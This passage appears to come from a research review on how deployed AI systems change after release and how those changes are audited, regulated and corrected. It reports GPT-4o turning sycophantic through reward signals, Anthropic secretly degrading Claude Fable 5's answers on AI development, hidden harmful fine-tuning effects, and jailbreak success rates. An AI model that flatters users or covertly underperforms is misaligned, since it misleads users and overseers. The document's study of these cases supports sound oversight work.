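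These percentages are rough. The totals differ because respondents could skip any question. With 31 answers, the share relying on human reviewers could be anywhere between about 59% and 89%, even if the sample were random. The sample wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and at events for people who build agents. They also looked for systems that had reached users, so teams whose agents failed are largely missing. The researchers present the results as evidence of how practitioners think, and recommend direct audits of deployed systems as a complement.

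### Who raises a problem and who can order a change

The people who raise a problem often have no formal role in looking for it. Some laws require companies to monitor their products, but participants in Do and colleagues' study mostly heard about problems informally, from colleagues, test users or strangers online. One participant changed research topic after reading Reddit comments about a video of the project.

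Warnings can be scattered across public complaints without anyone connecting them. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that, in hindsight, posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT clearly showed patterns of social impact. The researchers built PuLSE, a monitor that raises an alert when discussion topics change significantly, taking into account the release dates of new models and features. A person still has to interpret each alert, and the method can't detect harm to people who don't post, including many indirect stakeholders.

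Whoever notices a problem then has to persuade someone with the power to act. A doctoral student told Do and colleagues that an adviser had rejected an idea because of its possible harmful uses. Another researcher had worked on a computer vision project that helped a US intelligence agency spy on people, and had accepted this because the agency was funding the work. The adviser and the funder influenced the outcomes more than any method of anticipation could have. Companies can also overrule testers who notice a problem, as OpenAI did before releasing its GPT-4o update in 2025.

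When one company builds a product on another's model, authority over the system is split between them. Of the 20 cases Pan and colleagues studied, 17 used models whose weights the provider kept private. A product team using such a model controls the outer layers but can't correct the weights, and it may have to accept a new model when the provider withdraws the old one. A user's complaint about the weights has to go through the product team to the provider, which may have thousands of other customers with different wishes.

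Interview studies give little direct evidence of who in a company makes the final decision. When Pan and colleagues asked practitioners about their main priority in development, 38% chose technical performance and 3% chose governance. So few may have chosen governance because someone else handles it or because no one does.

A company can reduce the uncertainty by settling before release who will make the decision. It might let any engineer on duty switch off a feature that appears harmful, but require a manager and a second reviewer to switch it back on. The engineer will sometimes be wrong, but an unnecessary pause usually does less damage than letting a harm continue while people look for someone with authority. This reasoning fails for systems that people depend on from minute to minute, such as a hospital's alarm system, which can be more dangerous to switch off than to leave running.

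### When a fix for one group harms another

Authority matters most when a change would help some people and hurt others. Suppose that each month a forum's filter wrongly removes 80 posts by speakers of a dialect it misreads and misses 50 abusive posts aimed at a religious minority. If the operator made the filter less strict, wrongful removals would fall to 30 and missed abuse would rise to 90.

| | Wrongful removals | Missed abusive posts | Total if both count equally | Total if missed abuse counts double |
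|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present filter | 80 | 50 | 130 | 180 |
| Less strict filter | 30 | 90 | 120 | 210 |

The change looks like an improvement if the two errors are equally bad, but not if a missed abusive post counts for more than 1.25 times as much as a wrongful removal. The filter's accuracy can't determine how much worse one error is than the other, and the disagreement among Farsight's raters suggests that a panel of experts wouldn't produce a stable answer either. An engineer who picks a threshold to minimise total errors is treating both as equally bad, perhaps without realising it.

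The operator may be able to avoid the choice by retraining the filter on labelled examples of the dialect. This could reduce both kinds of error because the fault lies in what the filter has learned, whereas changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Retraining takes longer, so in the meantime the operator could have people review the removals of posts in that dialect. This approach is consistent with value sensitive design's advice on tensions between values.

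Sometimes no such change exists, or the operator can't afford it. A rule agreed in advance can then stop the team from choosing whichever measure favours the change it already prefers. The rule might forbid raising any group's errors by more than a tenth unless someone outside the product team approves and records the reasons. In the example, missed abuse would rise by 80%, so the team would need that approval to release the less strict filter. The rule is itself biased, because it protects groups from becoming worse off but does nothing for those the existing filter already treats badly, such as the dialect speakers, who could reasonably object to it.

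Researchers have published little about how product teams settle disputes like this. Employees may be unwilling or forbidden to describe an internal argument in an interview, and those who won it will remember it differently from those who lost. Meeting minutes and records of rejected changes would be better evidence, but companies rarely release them.

### Giving affected people a route to demand a change

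Several of Farsight's participants suggested remedies without being asked. After considering how a toxicity filter might silence people, two said that anyone whose post it removed should be able to appeal. Research on contestable AI develops this idea. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) cites a definition by Alfrink and colleagues, under which contestable systems are "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle". Such systems also set up a procedure that connects the people subject to a system's decisions with the people who control it.

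The words "throughout their lifecycle" make this broader than an appeal against one decision. The legal scholar Marco Almada, whom the paper also cites, argues for "contestability by design", in which people can intervene while developers are building a system as well as after it has made a decision.

Correcting the cause of an error can help far more people than correcting only the decisions that are successfully appealed. Suppose a benefits agency's model wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 5% of them appeal, and half of the appeals succeed. The agency corrects 25 decisions and leaves 975 wrong. If those 25 appeals reveal a common cause, such as a rule that mishandles irregular wages, and the agency is required to correct the rule and review earlier refusals, it could help many of the rest. Somebody has to compare the appeals with one another, and the agency has to be able to change the rule.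 A right to contest a decision is worth much less if the fault is in model weights that only a vendor can change.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, argue that the details of the procedure for challenging a decision also affect whether people feel fairly treated and satisfied. People may not know that a machine took part in a decision, or why it decided as it did, which leaves them little basis for a challenge. The organisation must also make many choices about the form of the process. A process can make people feel better treated without correcting many errors, so an operator should track how many successful challenges led to a change in the system as well as how satisfied people were.

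Contestability has drawbacks. The operator has to pay reviewers, and organised groups may file more challenges than people who are worse affected but have less time. Like Collingridge's veto, the procedure can also favour people who are content with the existing rule. Much of the case for contestable AI still rests on argument and design studies. *Contestable Camera Cars* uses speculative design, in which researchers present an imagined system to provoke discussion, so it can't show how often a public body would change a real system in response to a challenge.

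## Measurements and regulatory records of systems in use

People who successfully challenge an AI system still need to know whether its operator has changed it. Outsiders can check by asking the system the same questions on different dates and comparing the answers, or by reading the records that regulators require.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on eight tasks. The table shows some results for GPT-4.

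| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| The same questions with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to defeat refusals | Answered directly | 78.0% | 31.0% |
| Opinion survey questions | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Short programming problems | Code ran and passed the tests as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
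| US medical licensing questions | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches | Exact answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |

GPT-3.5 often changed in the opposite direction from GPT-4, and its score on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Chance explains little of this. GPT-3.5 changed its answers to 27% of the survey questions between versions, but running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Averages also hide some changes. GPT-4's accuracy on the medical questions fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the update corrected some errors and also made some correct answers wrong (negative flips).

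Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become less able. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the tests confused ability with behaviour. A model gains its abilities mainly during its initial training, which is expensive and which developers seldom repeat. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and can change how the model responds without removing an ability.

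The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported GPT-4's scores on them as 97.6% in March and 2.4% in June. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" would score 100% and one that always answers "composite" would score 0%, though neither can tell prime numbers from composite ones. In the essay's own test of 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

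Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, which produced the scores in the table. The fall from 84.0% to 51.1% still doesn't establish a loss of ability. They drew the composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and about two thirds of composites in that range end in 5 or an even digit. A model that called numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would score about 84%. The essay's test had excluded numbers with small factors, so this shortcut wouldn't have worked there.

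The programming result is easier to interpret. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running and would have broken any product that ran it directly. With the extra text removed, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, so the newer model wrote better programs.

The essay acknowledges that the operator of such a product would have had an outage either way. But the repair depends on whether the model lost an ability or only changed its behaviour. An operator can strip out formatting marks with a line of code, whereas restoring a lost ability may require a different model.

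### Changes under an unchanged name

Chen and colleagues compared the March and June versions, which OpenAI offered openly as separate snapshots. Later researchers have looked for changes that providers make without changing a model's name.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect changes in language models served through APIs. Before a model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it gives every candidate a probability, and some providers return the highest of these on request. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider. They compared the average log probabilities from one set of 24 requests with those from the next 24, and flagged a change when the difference was far above its usual level.

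Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Fireworks had 9 on its 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none on its 19. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because the weights are public. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

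AI systems can change between the periodic audits that some laws rely on. New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and they can rely on the result for up to a year. Chauvin and colleagues detected an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 42% chance of going a year without one. Rates differed widely between providers, however, and a detected change may not affect hiring decisions.

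Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether a bias audit would still hold after a year. Language models acted as a venture capital fund, deciding whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini sent 5,400 identical requests to the same dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again in September 2026.

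The snapshot favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. The nine effects that Facchini measured differed significantly between the two years when tested together, though no single effect did under the strictest test. A repeat five weeks after the second audit detected no change. The 2025 test didn't record which model the provider reported using, so the model can be identified only from the code that made the requests.

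Nobody could repeat the audit in the same way for the other three models from 2025. Their providers had retired two, and a hosting company had withdrawn the third from the service Facchini used. Their successors also favoured elite founders, though sometimes differently. With DeepSeek's older model, elite founders received funding 7 percentage points more often than others, and those who were funded got about €30,400 more than other funded founders. With the newer model, the gap in funding rates rose to 33 points, while the gap in amounts fell to about €9,400. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have thought the bias had shrunk.

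Larger shifts can appear within months. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how models respond to a simulated user who drifts into delusional beliefs. In August 2025, GPT-5, accessed through OpenAI's API, showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones, and in October that ratio was roughly reversed. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts, and the August results came from an earlier benchmark, so differences in how the two teams ran the test may explain part of the change.

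In the same experiments, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface (API) as in the ChatGPT app. An auditor who tests only the API may therefore misjudge the product the public uses.

The app can also change for a few days and change back. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked Anthropic's Sonnet 5 every day for the date its training knowledge ended. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August. Its other responses changed on the same days, although the scores it gave to presidential actions barely moved. A model's account of its own training is unreliable, but the timing of these changes suggests that Anthropic was serving another model or configuration under the same name.

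### Telling a real change from noise

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, criticises earlier studies of deployed models for not stating how small a change they could detect. Kaplan's remedy includes comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, where any difference must be noise, and then testing versions of the model that have been given a known amount of harmful training.

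Detecting a change in rare behaviour requires large samples. Suppose the share of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% between two versions of a system. To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the usual significance level, a tester needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version. With 200 answers from each, the tester would expect about one misaligned answer before the change and two after it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

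A model's settings can also hide a change in its behavior. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice of which up to three quarters was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained on correct advice, but with reasoning off they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An operator who turns off reasoning to save money could therefore expose a fault that tests with reasoning on had missed. Kaplan induced these changes deliberately in small models, so the experiment doesn't show how often providers' own updates have this effect.

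Providers could make outside checks much easier. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine providers disclose. Seven published numerical safety results, but none let an outsider verify that the model being served was the one in the safety report. Eight kept public release notes, but only two of those flagged changes relevant to safety. Six had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. One researcher scored the providers and another audited the evidence.

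It is technically possible to verify that at least part of a system has not changed. Replicate, a company that hosts models, labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the contents are the same. The other providers and hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered nothing equivalent.

### Medical devices and plans approved in advance

Regulators of medical devices have long had to decide which changes need a fresh review. In the United States, a maker generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has made an exception for changes covered by an approved predetermined change control plan. A plan has three parts:

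1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. The modification protocol, which contains the tests, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance against fixed pass marks and release the update.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

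Suppose software examines head scans and moves those with suspected bleeds to the front of a radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the maker to retrain it for new models of scanner. The protocol requires each new version to find at least 92% of the bleeds in a reserved set of 500 scans with bleeds, and to lose no more than one percentage point on any scanner already in use. If a new version finds 470 of the bleeds, or 94%, and passes the check on existing scanners, the maker can release it. If it finds 455, or 91%, the plan doesn't permit its release, however well it does on the new scanner.

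Suppose hospitals ask for a version that can clear patients to go home when it finds no bleed. The model might need little change, but its purpose would be different. When the original product misses a bleed, the scan stays in the queue for a radiologist to read later, but with the new version the patient may have left by then. The plan doesn't cover this change, so the maker has to apply again.

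In a third case, which falls between these two, radiologists discover after release that the software misses bleeds near metal implants, a fault nobody had foreseen. If the plan also allows retraining on additional scans from the same kinds of patient, the maker can correct the fault under it. If the correction requires a new input, such as the patient's surgical history, the maker has to decide under the ordinary rules whether to apply again. When writing the plan, the maker therefore has to foresee the kind of remedy but not the fault itself, much as UrbanSim's designers had to foresee the kind of question people would ask.

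Recalls provide a public record of faults serious enough to require action. The FDA counts corrections as well as removals as recalls, so a software patch can count as a recall even if the device stays in the hospital. Researchers can measure the time between a device's clearance for sale and its recall, but the result is easy to misread when the number of devices is growing or many are new.

Suppose the FDA clears 100 AI devices at the start of each year for five years, and each device has a constant 2% chance of a recall in any year. Over the five years, the devices accumulate 1,500 years of use and about 30 recalls. About 10 of those recalls, or a third, happen within a year of clearance, even though new devices are no riskier than old ones. To find out whether early recalls reflect poor testing before release, researchers have to divide the number of recalls at each device age by the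 total time devices of that age were in use. They also have to check the stated cause, because a recall of an AI device may concern a cable or a display rather than the AI.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before release, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For recruitment tools, the provider does this itself. A substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, requires a new assessment.

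The table applies this rule to a hypothetical tool that ranks job applications.

| Change | Planned in the first assessment? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The provider retrains the tool every month on new job adverts, within documented limits | Yes | No new assessment |
| The provider fixes a display fault | No | No new assessment, because compliance and purpose are unaffected |
| The provider adds a model that scores video interviews, with different error rates across groups | No | New assessment |
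| An employer adapts the tool to choose which staff to dismiss | No | New assessment, and the employer takes on the provider's duties |

The first and third changes could involve the same amount of retraining but are treated differently because the provider described one of them in advance and showed that the system would still comply.

After release, the provider must follow a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs. If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the organisations that use it. It must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. While investigating an incident, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might obscure the cause, so an immediate patch could conflict with the need to preserve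 evidence.

A provider that finds a serious fault must act at once, but if the repair is a substantial modification, the repaired version needs an assessment before release. The provider may have to disable the system in the meantime. If the design lets it switch off one function, such as the video scores, the rest can stay available.

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet, so there are no enforcement records to show how the rules on changes work in practice. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that was still a proposal when Nannini, Smith and colleagues wrote *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). It moved the start of the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

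Systems released before the relevant date are generally exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. The exemption spares providers from reassessing every old product, but it also gives them a reason to keep an old design when users would benefit from a new one.

### Systems that keep learning

A system that continues to learn in use may have no fixed version to assess. The provider can't list every state the system will reach, but under the Act it can use the first assessment to specify what the system may learn from, how much its performance may change and when it must stop.

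The provider has to limit the change in each update and also compare each version with the one it first assessed. Suppose the recruitment tool learns every week from the applicants whom employers choose, and its plan limits any weekly drop in a group's selection rate to 1% of the previous week's rate. If the rate fell by the full 1% every week, the tool would pass every weekly check, yet after a year it would select that group at 59% of the original rate.

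Agents can change their behaviour without being retrained, because they store memories and adjust their plans. Nannini and colleagues write that the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification remains unsolved for such systems. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider can't trace how its behaviour drifts. They based this on the law and on draft technical standards, some of which were confidential and subject to revision.

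A provider could avoid much of the difficulty by letting a separate copy of the system learn, testing that copy and releasing it as a new version. Users would wait longer for improvements, but everyone would know which version made a decision. This doesn't help if the product's value depends on remembering what a user told it an hour ago. In that case, the provider might keep the weights and permissions fixed and log the memory separately.

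### Approval of a version that somebody will replace

An approval or audit is evidence about the version examined, but a modifiable system is built to let people replace that version. The aims of examining a system and keeping it modifiable conflict most when a fault needs an urgent repair that nobody foresaw.

In the theory section's example, a surprise cost the flexible design 70, including 10 for each month of harm. If approving the change added five months, the cost would rise to 120. If an advance plan removed that delay for a quarter of such surprises, the average cost would fall only to 107.5, because the other three quarters of the repairs would still be delayed.

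The delay may still be worthwhile. If one repair in ten introduces a new fault that does 2,000 of damage, and reviewers catch half of these faults, review prevents an expected loss of 100 per repair, while the delay causes a loss of 50. If the new fault would do only 400 of damage, review prevents an expected loss of 20 and isn't worth the wait. This supports strict approval for software that detects brain bleeds and lighter checks for a tool that formats letters.

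Facchini proposes repeating audits whenever a model changes, instead of at fixed intervals, and recording the model version in every response. A company that buys a model from a provider depends on the provider to announce the change. Facchini found that providers' notice periods ranged from zero to six months, and that providers state them in documents they can edit. The company is responsible for a decision tool that the provider can change before the company has time to repeat the audit.

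Abraham and Bucknall propose that a large shift in a system's abilities or refusals should require a full new evaluation, a smaller drift in behaviour should require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt or a filter should require disclosure. These duties would cover layers of the system that rules based on training compute miss. They acknowledge that providers might tune their systems to the tests that trigger the duties, and they leave open where to set the thresholds.

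In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) propose that software do much of the checking, because a human assessment may be out of date as soon as it is finished. In their design, an "Inspector" program looks for breaches of the law and a "Mechanic" program repairs them, and the two repeat this until the system complies. The paper does not test a working system. The Mechanic's possible tools include fine-tuning, model editing and unlearning, all of which can cause damage that standard checks miss. An automatic repair could also be an unplanned change that needs its own assessment. It seems safer to build the Inspector first and have people decide on the repairs.

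### Gaps in the public record

Regulatory records cover only products that the law singles out. A general chatbot that gives poor advice about a headache may never appear in a database of medical devices, even if far more people use it than any approved product. Outside tests can fill part of this gap, but they detect only behaviour that testers thought to look for.

Records also seldom include the date when somebody first noticed a problem. A regulator may know when a maker reported a fault and when it released the correction, but the first complaint could have reached a help desk months earlier. Without this interval, which is *d* in the cost formula, researchers can't tell whether a fast correction followed a fast discovery.

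Under a predetermined change control plan, makers document each update in their own files, which the public normally can't read. Outsiders therefore can't count the updates that failed the protocol's tests, or the faults a maker left alone because the fix fell outside its plan. Regulators could collect both numbers without asking makers to publish their weights or data. Comparing these numbers across devices would give the first direct evidence of how often a plan written before release covers the changes that turn out to be needed.

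## Case reports of changes made after release

When a fault in a released AI product attracts public attention, the company responsible sometimes publishes an account of what went wrong and what it changed. These accounts can include details missing from regulatory records, such as when staff noticed the fault, what they tried first and what the repair made worse. But the company chooses what to include, and few faults get a published account.

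### A list of possible corrections

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists what a developer can do when a released model turns out to be dangerous. The paper focuses mainly on catastrophes, but its list is also useful for comparing responses to milder faults.

| Kind of correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block particular people, or keep access only for an approved list |
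| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour, or the number of applications that customers can build on the model |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter the model's answers, shorten the text it can take into account, or try to remove an ability by further training |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off the model's access to the web and other tools |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, switch off its computers, destroy it, or forbid its return until independent reviewers approve |

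Developers can combine these measures. In one case invented by O'Brien and colleagues, a company lets users send more prompts per hour, which makes it practical for the first time to run agents on the model. Some people then use agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit but exempts approved customers whose work is critical to safety, such as emergency services.

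The list mentions rollback only briefly, with a warning that a developer may also have to withdraw earlier versions if it isn't clear that reverting to one would solve the problem. It leaves out rewriting the system prompt, which was the first thing OpenAI tried when GPT-4o began to flatter its users.

A model becomes harder to withdraw completely as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to rely on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw models that customers have built into their own products, a problem Collingridge called entrenchment. They advise developers to arrange fallback systems in advance and to include the right to restrict access in their contracts.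 Developers can't make most of these corrections once they have published a model's weights.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode in unusual detail.

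OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff monitored early use and users' comments for two days, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they began rolling back to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable, but that was still less time than they had needed to notice the fault.

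The problem came from how OpenAI had trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

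A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer's total is 0.8 − 0.4*w* and the flattering one's is 0.5 + 0.4*w*, so training favours flattery once *w* passes 0.375. If *w* starts at 0 and three separate changes each add 0.15, the honest answer stays ahead after any one or two changes but falls behind after all three, and engineers who tested each change separately would find nothing wrong.

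OpenAI tested the combined update before release. The results of its automated tests were generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it because of their response, a decision it later called wrong.

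A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. The test therefore wasn't an independent check on whether the ratings were a good guide. The testers' unease was less precise evidence, but they were applying a different standard.

OpenAI's explanation changed within days. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The fuller account added the combination of changes as a cause, but was still an early assessment. OpenAI could roll the model back before finishing the diagnosis because it only needed to know that the old version was better. However, it had to give up the whole update, which, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), was also meant to improve how GPT-4o saved memories and solved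 scientific and mathematical problems.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to announce subtle updates as well as large ones. It had described the April update only briefly because it expected few people to notice the difference.

Two smaller cases in the release notes show that corrections come sooner when somebody is measuring the right thing. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automatic monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. The update was meant to improve the length of answers. On 10 January 2026, the company shortened two of GPT-5.2's thinking-time settings and unintentionally shortened a third, called Extended. It restored that setting on 4 February, 25 days later. Restoring a setting is among the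 easiest repairs to a product, so most of the delay probably came before anybody decided to do it. OpenAI doesn't say when or how its staff found the mistake.

### Users' attachment to GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in place of GPT-4o and stopped letting users choose the older model. Many users complained that GPT-5 seemed cold. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged mistakes in the release, restored GPT-4o for paying users and had GPT-5's tone made warmer. The restored model was a different version from the sycophantic one of April, which OpenAI had already withdrawn.

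In October 2025, OpenAI also added a section to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if a user thinks of it as a companion. Earlier that month, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress.

Giving users a choice of models resolves only part of this conflict. If some people like a warm assistant and others a brisk one, each can choose the one they prefer. But if a warm assistant makes lonely people lonelier, the people most at risk may be the ones who choose it. Offering GPT-4o only to subscribers doesn't address that risk either, since it selects people by their willingness to pay.

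Users' attachment to a model also entrenches it, and fallback systems can't relieve this. A company that uses a model to sort invoices will usually accept another that sorts them equally well, but someone who misses a model's manner may regard any replacement as a loss, even one that scores better on every test.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, having announced the change on 29 January, but developers could still use the model through the API. The company also adjusted the personality of its newer model, GPT-5.2 Instant, twice. On 22 January, it changed the system prompt to make the model more conversational. On 10 February, it released an update intended to make answers "more measured and grounded in tone". The two aims are compatible, but the first was closer to what users had wanted since August, and the second to what safety staff had wanted.

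The OpenAI release notes don't describe the retirement of GPT-4o as a safety measure, so it would be a mistake to count it as one. OpenAI gave users only 15 days' notice, compared with 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, whose retirements it announced in May 2026. Complaints are a poor guide to whether people were better off without GPT-4o, because anyone who benefited had little reason to write about it.

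### Shorter answers and more errors in GPT-6 Luna

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Luna had begun to reach free users on 8 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI published test results for the update in an addendum to Luna's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. Infobae (2026) reports these figures from it:

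| Measure | Version of 7 October | Version of 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

HealthBench is OpenAI's set of health questions, scored out of 100, and MentalHealthBench covers mental health situations. The new version's answers were about 12% shorter than the old one's, and every health score fell. The new version also had higher rates of factual error on all six of OpenAI's measures, although it still did better than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, so the size of the increase is unclear.

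The fall of about 3 points on MentalHealthBench is probably not due to chance. The new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score was equally uncertain and the two errors were independent, the difference has a standard error of about 1.4, and the fall is 2.2 times that. The score on HealthBench Hard fell by a larger proportion, 16%, which suggests that people with difficult questions lost more than the headline figure indicates. These averages don't show how many answers were negative flips.

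OpenAI knew much more about this trade-off than it had about GPT-4o's. It measured the loss of accuracy, published it and released the update anyway. Outsiders cannot tell how much flattery the update removed. According to the AI news site Mixed, cited by Infobae, OpenAI's announcement contained no example conversations and did not compare how much the two versions flattered people.

The drawback also affects some users more than others. The update applies to people on the free plan, on the cheaper Go plan, or not logged in. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after they use up their GPT-6 message allowance. A free user who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together might well accept a longer answer if it were more reliable. OpenAI could in principle shorten answers in general and route health questions to a different version.

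### Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners, but adds safeguards against misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

Anthropic let Fable 5 answer requests about building frontier language models, but made the answers less effective without telling the user. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the system card's original wording, which listed methods including prompt changes and steering, a way of adjusting a model's internal activity as it runs. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, found the disclosure in one paragraph of a 319-page document. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03%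 of traffic.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic would increase its lead by using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. The policy expert Dean Ball thought the move would strengthen suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

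Anthropic apologised on 10 June and announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they did for cybersecurity and biology, and that developers using the API would receive a reason. A changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revised description on 11 June. The company kept the restriction itself because, in its view, it is risky to help other developers build powerful systems faster if they lack adequate safeguards.

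Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. According to Anthropic, people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which let the company release Fable 5 sooner with very few false positives. Anthropic came to think this was the wrong trade-off. Willison would have preferred the company to drop the restriction altogether.

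Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the correction. False positives can easily outnumber the requests a filter is meant to catch. If 0.03% of requests are ones it should catch, a million requests contain 300 of them. A broader classifier that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false positives, more than three for each request it was meant to catch.

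But false alarms are also easier to correct when users can see them. A researcher who gets a notice can report that the classifier mistook a harmless statistics question for frontier development. With a hidden safeguard, the same researcher would get a poor answer and might blame the model or the prompt. Anthropic would have lost some of the reports it needed to improve the filter, and outsiders would have struggled to tell whether the filter had broadened over time.

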